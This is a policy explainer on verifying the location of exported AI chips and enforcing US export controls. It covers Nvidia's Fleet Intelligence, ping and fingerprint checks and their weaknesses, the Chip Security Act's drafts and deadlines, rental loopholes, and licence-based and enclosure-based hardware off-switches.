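During 2026 the service became less optional. In November, Tom's Hardware reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. On 30 November Nvidia announced a wider expansion of its export control programmes. It will require all "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPU computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they can confirm the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits.

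Nvidia said the Fleet Intelligence service covered more than 100,000 GPUs. A month earlier, a company spokesperson had told Tom's Hardware that tens of millions of GPUs were in service in approved countries. If both figures count the same kinds of GPU, Fleet Intelligence covers at most about 1 per cent of them.

Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chip models it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery but has disclosed no penalties.

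Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically get location data from every customer. An honest cloud company can use Fleet Intelligence to show an auditor that its chips are in the right country, but a company that has sold some of its chips to smugglers has no reason to volunteer the data. Making the software a condition of supply at least gives Nvidia grounds to question a customer that has not installed it, or that has enrolled only 600 of the 1,000 chips it bought.

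### Chips that do not answer

A smuggled chip will probably never send a reply that reveals its location in China. Its new owner can block the messages or disconnect the server from the internet, and the chip will keep working. The regulator then sees that a chip recorded as belonging to a Malaysian company has stopped replying. To make use of this, the regulator needs a register of who bought each chip and where it should be. IAPS therefore recommends combining delay checks with a central register.

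A chip may also fail to reply for innocent reasons. It cannot reply while it is in a crate or a warehouse, and Avellar notes that delay checks give little information about shipping and storage. This is a serious gap because smugglers can divert chips before anyone installs them. Chips in lawful use can also stop replying when they break, are switched off, or run in a secure network with no outside connection.

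Suppose a regulator is tracking 100,000 chips. Smugglers have taken 500, and 2 per cent of the rest are silent on a given day for ordinary reasons. About 2,500 chips will fail to answer, and only one in five of those will be smuggled. If the regulator waited three months before acting, perhaps only 0.2 per cent of the lawful chips would still be silent. About seven in ten of the silent chips would then be smuggled, but their new owners would have had three months to use them.

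Looking at groups of chips helps to avoid this trade-off. If a few chips in a data centre are silent while the rest answer normally, the silent ones are probably broken. If none of the 1,000 chips one reseller delivered has ever answered, a regulator has good reason to send an inspector at once. IAPS expected regulators to monitor groups such as all the chips one customer bought or one company shipped.

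If a chip has always answered a server in about 5 milliseconds and suddenly starts taking 40, somebody may have moved it. IAPS cautions that a change in the data centre's connection or in the wider internet could cause the same delay. A slower reply is therefore a reason to ask the owner about it, but it doesn't prove smuggling.

Critics object that even a correct location may reveal little. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. According to Voltgrid News, CSET's study acknowledges this limit. A ping cannot show who is using a chip, and a Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia without moving any hardware.

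Knowing where a chip is still helps, even though the objection is correct about remote use. A company that rents chips abroad depends on an owner who keeps records, must obey local law and can end the contract. Once smugglers have brought chips into China, American officials can do much less about them.

### What happens if someone steals the key

The timing check relies on only the chip being able to sign with its key. If a smuggler extracts the key from a chip in Shenzhen, an ordinary computer in Singapore can use a copy to answer the landmark server within a millisecond. The signature will be valid and the timing right, even though the chip is 2,600 kilometres away. This is worse for the regulator than no reply, because the system wrongly confirms that the smuggled chip is where it should be.

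*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) considers this a realistic danger. It points out that Nvidia did not design its confidential computing features to resist advanced attacks by someone who has the hardware. In the laboratory, researchers with physical access have extracted secrets from other kinds of chip, and similar methods might work on a GPU. Smugglers, like the captors of a tank, can work on the chip for as long as they like.

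The attacker has to extract a separate key from every chip, so someone who smuggles 500 chips has to do this 500 times without damaging chips that may cost tens of thousands of dollars each. This would deter a small trader if the work took days of a specialist's time. It would be a smaller obstacle for a government, or for anyone who found a method that was quick and cheap to repeat. Engineers could also put the chip in an enclosure that erases the key when somebody opens it.

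### Fingerprints of individual GPUs

Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by its physical irregularities instead of a stored key. Two GPUs of the same model have tiny manufacturing differences that software can measure. Like the random grains in Sandia's particle tag, these differences arise by chance and can't be moved to another object.

Their program makes the GPU's many processing units race to update a shared counter. Each unit repeatedly reads the counter and adds one to it. The number it reads depends on how many other units reached it first, which depends on small differences in the hardware. The program records the results of many rounds as the fingerprint.

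If a chip had only one fingerprint, a cheat could save the answer to the first check and send it again. The program therefore starts from a random number, or seed, which determines which parts of each unit are used and how long they wait. A different seed produces a different fingerprint from the same chip. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many seeds. A landmark server would later send the chip one of those seeds, time the reply and compare the fingerprint with the record. The server would use each seed only once.

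Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented H200 GPUs, running it ten times on each with each of two seeds. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the manufacturer's record and the other two as later checks. The closest record belonged to the right GPU in 98.8 per cent of single checks. When they ran each check twice and used the better match, they identified the right GPU every time. In another test, on eight GPUs with 16 seeds, the fingerprints differed clearly from one seed to the next.

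These are good results for a first attempt, but the sample is small. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the paired checks goes down to 98.5 per cent, so the true error rate could be as high as 1.5 per cent. Across 100,000 chips, that would mean up to 1,500 errors in each round of checks. The test was also easier than a real inspection, because the right answer was always among the 24 recorded GPUs. The program picks the closest record, so it would match even an unregistered GPU to one of them. A working system would also need a threshold for rejecting poor matches.

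It is also unclear whether a fingerprint lasts. Tee and Happel say it still needs testing after transport, after a restart, across a range of temperatures and over the life of the chip. Alpay and Alpay offer some evidence from a different kind of fingerprint, based on how long each processing unit takes to reach different parts of the memory. They ran one GPU at full load for six hours and measured it 358 times. The pattern barely changed, with typical fluctuations of 0.025 per cent of the average delay. But six hours is short compared with the several years a data centre may use a chip.

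Alpay and Alpay also distinguished two GPUs with 100 per cent accuracy. These were different products, with 170 and 188 processing units, so the software may have distinguished the models instead of the individual chips. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and rely on earlier research for the claim that chips of the same model differ. Tee and Happel's experiment on 24 chips of the same model is better evidence for that claim.

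Registering a chip for five years of daily checks would take about 12 hours, assuming eight runs of 2.9 seconds for each seed, as in Tee and Happel's test. Registering it for weekly checks would take less than two hours. Chips that customers already own have no factory record, and a dishonest owner could present a different chip for late registration.

The 2.9-second running time causes a more serious difficulty. The landmark server has to distinguish the signal's travel time from the GPU's computing time, which is far longer. A cheat who made the program run 1 per cent faster would save 29 milliseconds. A signal needs only 26 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back through fibre, so the chip could answer from Shenzhen and appear to be in Singapore. The cheat might speed up the program by running the chip above its normal speed or by finding a more efficient version of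 the program. Ordinary variation in the running time would also help to hide the extra distance.

The fingerprint is also secure only if nobody can simulate a particular GPU fast enough to answer in its place, which Tee and Happel do not claim to have shown. They recommend repeatedly trying to break the method and developing many different fingerprint programs so that a cheater could never be sure which one the next challenge would use.

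A regulator could not get around the slow program by timing a quick signature and asking for the fingerprint separately. If someone had stolen the key, a computer in Singapore could answer the timed challenge while the real chip in Shenzhen supplied the fingerprint.

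## The Chip Security Act and who would enforce it

A landmark server can detect that a chip has stopped responding, but someone still has to find the chip and penalise whoever moved it. The Chip Security Act would give that job to the US Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already enforces the export controls. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who supports the bill, described its aim in December 2026: "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The journalist Maggie Eastland quoted her in a report that congressional leaders had agreed to put the bill into the annual defence policy act.

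### Signs of diversion

*Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December 2026 that some of the company's chips had been diverted to China. He did so after nearly 12 hours of closed questioning in Congress. Huang also maintained in writing that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. Both statements could be true, since a chip may pass through several resellers after Nvidia sells it. But US export law treats wilful avoidance of the facts as knowledge, so investigators will look for warning signs that Nvidia ignored.

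In March 2026 a grand jury indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). American authorities have also investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company, for possible export violations. These cases show that the authorities suspect organised diversion, but not its scale, because the cases involve only the people investigators have found.

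Trade figures give an indirect idea of the scale of chip smuggling. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Joe Biden, called Southeast Asia a massive smuggling hub in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. He said Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia ranked third, fourth, fifth and eighth among the world's importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. But these imports also supply data centres that keep their chips and rent them out, including to Chinese companies, so the figures do not show how many chips crossed into China.

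### Which chips and which mechanisms

The most detailed recent wording of the Chip Security Act is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the act's sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, offered to the House defence bill in late June. It covers advanced AI chips for data centres and the computers that contain them, but excludes ordinary central processors, chips that mainly route network traffic, and every chip inside the United States.

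The duty would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. Under this wording, a chip already in a Malaysian data centre would need no new mechanism until it changed hands or left the country. The scheme would therefore start with a large stock of untagged chips.

Each covered chip would need a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether somebody has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern. Those destinations are the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and any others the Commerce Secretary adds. The text accepts four kinds of mechanism:

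- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chip should be
- periodic statements by an American company, its subsidiary or another body the Secretary considers reliable, confirming that it can account for all the chips
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server
- any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that the Secretary decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

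An American company that vouches for its chips must keep continuous and secure control over them, including their repair and disposal. That would suit a large cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad, but not a reseller. The bill calls the company's statements "attestations", although they are not messages signed by a chip.

Under the June text of the bill, the Secretary could accept audits instead of pings and never require a ping. The Secretary could also set different rules for different regions and companies, such as pings for resellers in Southeast Asia and yearly inventories for a university in Japan. Press accounts often describe the bill as a tracking requirement, though. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, for example, reports that chipmakers would have to track the location of their advanced processors.

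Two limits protect the chip's owner. The text does not direct the Secretary to require physical hardware changes for location checks, or to require mechanisms "that may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A chip in China could therefore fail every check and keep working. The clause restricts how officials may read this Act, but it does not forbid chipmakers from fitting a kill switch or limit the government's other enforcement powers.

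The Secretary could waive any of the requirements only after finding that they unduly burden American competitiveness, conflict with national security, and leave the government unable to deal with competing foreign chips through its existing export powers. Congress would have to receive a detailed quantitative justification at least 30 days in advance.

### How the bill changed

In May 2025, Huizenga introduced a stricter bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which would have required location verification on every covered chip within 180 days. Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares that text with the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. Rehman, a blogger, admits to having no legal experience but quotes the clauses in full, so readers can check the comparison.

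| | May 2025 | March 2026 (committee) | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must establish | The chip's location | Whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip | Whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip |
| Deadline for requiring it | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports to BIS | Required when a licence holder has credible information about diversion or tampering | Required when a mechanism cannot rule out diversion | Optional: the final rule "may include" the duty |
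| First study of better mechanisms | One year | Two years | Two years |
| Adding mechanisms that the Secretary finds appropriate | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, already contains much of the softening: the one-year deadline, the list of acceptable mechanisms and the kill-switch clause. Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. That is plausible, but the draft gives no reasons for its changes.

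The study of further mechanisms also became narrower. The May 2025 bill required the Secretary to examine "workload verification", meaning checks on what a chip is computing, and ways to alter the functionality of illegally acquired chips. The second could have led to a remote kill switch. The June 2026 text omits both, though it lets the Secretary study any other method of preventing unauthorised use. It keeps the original bill's useful requirement to estimate what it would cost to defeat each mechanism on a large scale. Tag developers have often left that question until last, as the Buddy Tag's designers did.

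Under the May 2025 text, an exporter had to report "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, and a chip that merely stopped responding might not have counted. The committee's version required a report whenever the mechanism failed to confirm that nobody had diverted the chip, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, so a chip that stopped responding would have been enough. The June text keeps that better trigger but lets the Commerce Department decide whether to impose the duty at all. If the department left it out, this Act would not require a chipmaker to tell anyone, even if it learned that 1,000 chips had stopped responding.

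### From a committee vote to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), a lobbying appeal sent the day before, urged members to support it as a bipartisan national security measure. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast argued that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they will not end up with the Chinese military. The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reports that the committee advanced the bill 42 to 0.

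Supporters then looked for a larger bill to which they could attach the Chip Security Act. The National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy, has passed every year for half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), circulated in July by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that a Senate amendment to the defence act would include the Chip Security Act and two related measures. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

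By November the Senate's version contained all three, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The Trump administration had commented on the related bills but had not endorsed them. Political support grew that month.

On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three bills needed. Eastland's sources said that the bills had changed little and that leaders might release the full package within days. As of 5 December, leaders had not published the final text, and Congress had not passed it. The June wording is therefore only a guide to what the law may require. Whether companies must report missing chips will depend on the final text.

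The bill could still fail. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded negotiators to remove a different chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defence package. Other parts of the current package are also contentious. Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reports that 12 senators want to remove provisions on military cooperation with Israel.

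If the president signed the June text on 31 December 2026, its main deadlines would fall as follows.

| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 July 2027 | The Commerce Department tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 27 September 2027 | It publishes draft regulations |
| 31 December 2027 | It issues the final rule and requires the mechanisms |
| 31 December 2028 | It completes the first study of better mechanisms |
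| 31 December 2030 | It requires any improvements that came out of that study |

### One alert, from Malaysia to Washington

Suppose an exporter ships 1,000 chips to a cloud company in Malaysia in 2028, under a rule that requires pings, and 100 of them later stop responding. Whoever operates the landmark server will notice first. The June text does not specify whether the operator would be the chip's designer, the exporter or a contractor. It leaves regulations to determine who has to report and how the parties share information.

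The responsible company would get a reasonable time to check whether the network had failed or the mechanism needed repair. If the chips stayed silent and the final rule included the reporting duty, the company would notify BIS. An official could then compare the 100 serial numbers with a register of every covered chip, its location and its user. But the Act permits the Secretary to keep such a register without requiring it. Rehman thinks it should be compulsory, and the example supports that view, because without a register BIS would have to ask each company in the chain what it had sold and to whom. The text would at least let BIS demand answers from designers, distributors, sellers and even the firms responsible for a chip's physical security. The May 2025 version covered only companies that held an export licence or other authorisation.

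Next, somebody has to visit the data centre. The text allows the Secretary to verify a chip's location in any suitable manner, but American officials cannot enter a building in Malaysia without the owner's consent or the Malaysian government's help. Their main leverage is that they can refuse future export licences for sales to a company that turns them away. That gives a company that wants to expand a reason to cooperate, but a shell company set up to buy one consignment can close before the inspector arrives.

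The bill treats a proven breach of its rules as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. These penalties are severe for an American exporter or anyone with property in the United States. But a reseller who stays in China or another country that will not extradite may never face them, and the 100 chips would meanwhile keep running.

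### Ten more officials

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), an official cost estimate for the committee's version of the bill, projects that BIS would need about ten more full-time employees to carry it out. At an average of $240,000 each a year, they would cost about $12 million from 2026 to 2031, if Congress provided the money. The annual cost would be roughly half of one per cent of the $450 million that the administration requested for the bureau for 2027.

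The ten would finalise regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and write reports to Congress. The estimate does not list inspecting foreign data centres among their tasks. If 2,500 chips out of 100,000 went silent on the same day, as in the previous section's example, each of the ten would have 250 cases. Companies could resolve most of them themselves, and officials could investigate whole consignments instead of single chips, but ten people could not pursue many cases across several countries.

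The Budget Office also expects the bill to expose very few additional people to penalties, adding less than $500,000 to government revenue over ten years. This forecast doesn't measure smuggling, but it is hard to reconcile with the hope that the Act will deter smugglers through punishment. The Act may have more effect through denied licences, which the office expects to increase, and through sellers becoming more careful about their customers.

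New rules also achieve little if officials do not enforce them. McGuire, who wants further rules, says the Trump administration had not been enforcing the anti-smuggling regulations it inherited. Julian Gewirtz, another former Biden official, pointed out in the same discussion that the Commerce Department credited the Treasury and the National Security Council, in a press release, with writing its newest export rule. Gewirtz took this as a sign that the department lacked credibility. The Biden administration wrote many of the earlier rules, so both men have a reason to defend them. But the bill would not make an unwilling department open more investigations.

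Much of the daily checking would fall to Nvidia. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the company, besides requiring foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, is creating a team for national security and global intelligence. TechRadar adds that a new chief compliance officer will report directly to Huang. Nvidia knows its customers much better than BIS does, but it also profits from selling to them. That conflict of interest makes the optional reporting duty more important, because a company whose customer comes under suspicion has a commercial reason to delay reporting.

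### Whether the technology is ready and safe

An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that chip tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. Nvidia weakened the second objection when it decided to require many foreign customers to use Fleet Intelligence, because software that Nvidia can supply for audits is evidently feasible in some form.

The first part is harder to dismiss because Fleet Intelligence has so far run mostly for customers who chose to install it, and nobody has published a test in which owners of thousands of chips tried to deceive the system. The bill deals with this uncertainty by calling for techniques that are feasible when it becomes law and by allowing audits as an alternative. This makes compliance easier, but it also lets the Secretary choose a weak mechanism if a strong one seems unproven.

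A mechanism that communicates with a chip could also give hackers a new way in. The June text requires the later studies to examine this risk, and it does not direct the Secretary to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The July 2025 draft lacked the word "meaningfully", so the later wording allows small risks. A ping needs only a signed reply, so it gives an attacker less to exploit than a channel for changing the chip's settings.

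The records may be the more attractive target, because a complete register would show where America's allies keep their most powerful computers and who uses them. Audits would have the same problem, since they also produce lists. If the register listed a chip's country but not its building, a leak would do less harm, but an inspector would need to get the address from the company.

### Lost sales and foreign distrust

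Critics fear that buyers will avoid tagged American chips. China condemned the legislation when the three bills moved towards the defence act in July. The Chinese embassy's spokesman, Liu Chang, warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains and told the United States to stop turning trade and technology into weapons, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. He criticised export controls in general, so his statement does not show that location checks cause more offence than an outright ban on sales.

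Direct losses in China should be small, because the most advanced chips are not meant to go there. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. Huang raises a more serious worry, arguing that shutting Nvidia out of China gives the Chinese company Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips. The Business Times considers this the best remaining argument against the restrictions. But it applies mainly to the ban on sales, because the Chip Security Act would not stop a sale that the export rules allow.

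Buyers elsewhere, such as Malaysian or Gulf companies, may instead worry that a foreign government that can locate their chips will later want to switch them off. Ukraine's experience with SpaceX's satellite service shows that a buyer can lose part of a service without warning. The kill-switch clause addresses part of this concern, but a later Congress could repeal it.

Supporters reply that tags could open markets, because a government that can check where its chips are has less reason to refuse a licence. Under the June text, the Secretary would recommend whether countries that receive chips with security mechanisms should get more flexible treatment. Buyers would therefore accept the checks immediately with no guarantee of easier access later.

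### Predictable inspections and slow deadlines

Rehman objects to the bill's use of the word "periodic" to describe audits. An owner who knows the date can prepare for it, so inspectors need to arrive at random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspectors sometimes do. The bill doesn't rule out surprise visits, and the Commerce Department could require them in its regulations. But audits scheduled for every January would also count as "periodic".

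Advance notice of an inspection helps a chip smuggler less than it helps a country with hidden missiles. The country can drive its extra missiles away, but the smuggler has to replace missing chips, which may mean bringing them back from China or borrowing others of the same model. Borrowed chips will pass if the inspector only counts servers in a rack, but not if the inspector checks serial numbers or requires a signed reply from each chip. How the inspector identifies the chips is therefore at least as important as the notice period.

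Rehman also criticizes the deadlines, pointing out that basic mechanisms might not become compulsory until December 2027 and improved ones until about four years after the Act becomes law. These are upper limits, so the department may act sooner. The delay gives it time to consult engineers and foreign governments and to fit the rules to other countries' privacy laws. But companies will keep exporting chips in the meantime, and under the June wording those chips would need no mechanism as long as they stayed with the same user in the same place. A year's delay could therefore affect enforcement for as long as the chips remain useful.

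### Computing power rented abroad

A Chinese company that can rent chips in Malaysia does not have to smuggle them. ChinaTalk estimates that rented computing supplies two-fifths of China's AI computing power. If that is about right, even perfect location checks would not have affected that share, because the rented chips are where their owners declared them.

Existing law covered purchases better than rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore could not freely buy the chips, but it could rent them from a Malaysian owner.

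In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a 132-page rule aimed at this gap. According to McGuire, a company with a large stock of AI chips may rent Chinese customers the equivalent of only about 200 of the most advanced Blackwell chips, or 800 H100s, without a licence. Training or running a leading AI model takes thousands of chips, sometimes hundreds of thousands. The rule also treats a company that already provided at least half of its computing power to Chinese customers as having broken the earlier controls, which could expose past deals to prosecution.

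The rule also requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. This would help BIS enforce the Chip Security Act, because it would know about a large purchase before the chips shipped and could attach conditions to it. McGuire expects smugglers to move to countries without the requirement, such as Nepal or Bhutan, and wants the government to oversee every large purchase worldwide.

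Location checks do little to enforce the rental cap, because officials need to know who is paying for the computing time and who owns that customer. For that, they depend on the cloud company's records. A Chinese firm could hide behind an intermediary, or rent 200 chips from each of 50 suppliers for a total of 10,000. However, chips scattered across suppliers are far less useful for training one large model than the same number wired together.

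The rental rule does not apply inside the United States, which McGuire calls a huge loophole. Chinese companies could move their work from data centres in Johor, in southern Malaysia, to Northern Virginia. The AI Overwatch Act's remote-access provisions concern overseas data centres, and the Chip Security Act exempts chips on American soil. A Chinese company could therefore train a model on chips in Northern Virginia without moving the chips or triggering an alert.

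## AI chips that need permission to run

The Chip Security Act would help officials notice that a chip was missing, but its June text does not direct anyone to disable it. With an operating licence, a chip runs only while it holds a recent permission signed by an authority, such as a government regulator, so the authority can disable a smuggled chip by not renewing its permission.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that an expiring permission is the only reliable kind of remote off switch. Anyone holding the chip, such as a thief, could block a stop command by unplugging the network cable. But the disconnected chip could not receive its next licence from the authority, so it would stop running when its current one expired.

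### What a licence contains

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a simple version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. Each licence is a small file that gives the number of one chip, a number for the licence itself, and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. A clock cycle is one tick of the timer that keeps a processor's parts in step. The regulator signs the file with a private key. The chip then goes through these steps:

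1. When the chip starts, its firmware searches the memory for a licence.
2. It compares the chip number in the licence with the chip's own, so that an owner cannot use one licence on a thousand chips.
3. It accepts only a licence number higher than the last one used, so that nobody can use a licence twice.
4. It checks the signature with the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware.
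5. If everything matches, it records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter. The meter counts down as the chip runs, and at zero the chip stops until it has another valid licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use them up in just under eight days.

A licence can also cover a set amount of computation, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains. When the allowance ends, the chip may slow down instead of stopping. Slowing does less damage if the authority makes a mistake, but it also lets a thief keep using a stolen chip.

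The chip needs no internet connection. An owner could email a list of chip numbers to the regulator and load the licences by hand, so the method would work in a secure data centre that a landmark server cannot reach.

### Stolen chips and failed renewals

Suppose thieves take 1,000 chips on day 10 of a 30-day licence, and the authority learns of the theft and refuses to renew the licences. Each chip can still run for 20 days, which gives the thieves 20,000 chip-days of computing. With one-day licences, they would get at most 1,000 chip-days.

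Shorter licences also make honest owners more dependent on the renewal service. The table assumes that thieves take 1,000 chips at a random moment and that, separately, the renewal service fails for three days. It also assumes 100,000 lawful chips, whose licences expire on evenly spread dates and are renewed only when they expire.

| Licence length | Average use left to thieves (chip-days) | Lawful chips stopped after three days | Lawful use lost (chip-days) |
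|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 500 | 100% | 250,000 |
| 7 days | 3,500 | 43% | 64,000 |
| 30 days | 15,000 | 10% | 15,000 |
| 90 days | 45,000 | 3% | 5,000 |

Renewing licences early makes the trade-off much easier. If chips with 30-day licences renew when seven days remain, a three-day failure stops none of them. The average use thieves get rises only from 15,000 to 18,500 chip-days, because a stolen chip now has 7 to 30 days left on its licence. For longer failures, Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, suggests sending licences by satellite or carrying them to the data centre on a storage device.

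The figure of 20,000 chip-days also depends on the licence surviving a loss of power. In Petrie's 2024 design, a chip loses the unused part of its allowance when it is switched off. Thieves who unplugged the chips to move them would get nothing from the current licence, though they could use any spare licences stored on the chips. The regulator could limit these spares by issuing more licences only after an owner proved that the old ones had been used. The drawback of the design is that honest owners would need a new licence after every power cut.

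Licensing doesn't help if the authority doesn't know about the theft. A dishonest reseller could sell the chips to smugglers and keep applying for licences in its own name, much as Russian forces paid Ukrainians to register Starlink terminals. Licensing therefore also needs location checks or inspections. If licences were combined with location checks, a chip that stopped answering a landmark server would stop working.

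### Ten thousand locks on one chip

Petrie concluded from Nvidia's public documents that the H100 already had the main security features needed for firmware-based licensing. These features prevent the chip from starting with altered firmware, or with an older version that has no licence check. But they do not fully protect against someone who can tamper with the hardware. A determined attacker might also interfere with the meter or the mechanism that halts the chip.

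Petrie's 2025 design would spread thousands of small "security blocks" across a new chip. Each block generates a random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number. Each block also performs a simple operation the chip needs to work, such as routing data, and stops when the allowance runs out. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

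A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. The blocks contain only the authority's public key, so there is no secret on the chip to steal, whereas location checks do require one. But the public key is built permanently into the circuit, so nobody could replace it on chips already sold if the authority's private key leaked. Petrie would give different batches of chips different keys to limit the damage from a leak.

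The design is meant to stop a secret billion-dollar project from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Petrie treats a government that attacks openly as a harder case. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) points out that the blocks would be spread across the chip and exposed, with no single barrier around them.

### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

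A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, puts that barrier around the whole chip. David Dalrymple developed the original idea, and the British research agency ARIA commissioned a three-part study of it. A second, simpler processor, called the "guarantee processor", sits beside the AI chip and can read the data going in and out. It checks what the AI chip is doing against a set of rules and can block work that breaks them.

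A sealed enclosure surrounds both processors. If it is only tamper-evident, an inspector can see later that someone opened it, which is enough to deter an owner who fears being caught but not one who has decided to break the rules openly. To guard against the second kind of owner, the enclosure has to be tamper-responsive, meaning that it reacts when someone breaks in. One method is to embed a fine conducting mesh in the walls. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical resistance, and sensors detect the change, running on a battery when the main power is off. The device then erases its keys and can permanently disable the AI chip, for example by blowing microscopic fuses.

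A licence says only whether a chip may run, whereas a flexHEG could enforce rules about what it runs. Petrie and colleagues list several possibilities:

- a limit on the total computation used to train one model
- a halt to training if the developer skips a required safety test or the model fails it
- permission to run a powerful model only on approved devices with its safeguards in place
- a restriction on where the chip can work, based on replies from landmark servers.

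The limit on training is difficult to enforce because thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange results. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes that each guarantee processor attach a list to its outgoing data, showing how many calculations each chip has contributed. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 calculations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. The true total is 3,000, but if the chips passed along only a single total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With a separate entry for each chip, A's 2,000 are counted only once. Even for a million chips, the list would take up only about 30 megabytes.

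A developer could try to evade the limit by saving a half-trained model and loading it into a "new" training run as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest delaying large transfers of outside data for months unless an auditor has checked them. If each run could use 10²⁶ calculations and each restart took three months, reaching a total of 10²⁷ would take about two and a half years.

No processor can enforce a rule that depends on the purpose of a calculation, because it cannot observe that purpose. A search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. Dalrymple had hoped that the devices could enforce their rules without revealing their location or owner to any authority. Petrie and colleagues consider this infeasible for early versions, which would need occasional inspections and therefore a register of owners and locations.

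### Heat, repairs and untrusted factories

An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater. An enclosure around the chip alone would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger one needs openings for air or cooling pipes, and an attacker could try to reach the chip through them. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air openings with a metal-coated foam that blocks any direct line to the chip. Alternatively, liquid could circulate entirely inside the enclosure and pass its heat through the wall.

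The owner must also be able to repair broken chips, although somebody could tamper with the box each time it is opened. If 3 per cent of chips fail in a year, the chance that a box will need repair that year is 3 per cent with one chip, 22 per cent with eight and 89 per cent with 72. Manufacturers could include spare chips and leave the broken ones inside. This is wasteful, but larger boxes are quicker to design because they do not have to fit closely around one model of chip.

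Companies already sell tamper-responsive enclosures for small security processors. Nobody has publicly broken the four with the highest American security rating, though an older IBM device has been broken. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but they could not estimate the cost per device. If opening each enclosure took a specialist a week, unlocking 10,000 chips would keep 100 specialists busy for about two years. A software flaw, however, might let an attacker unlock all of them at once.

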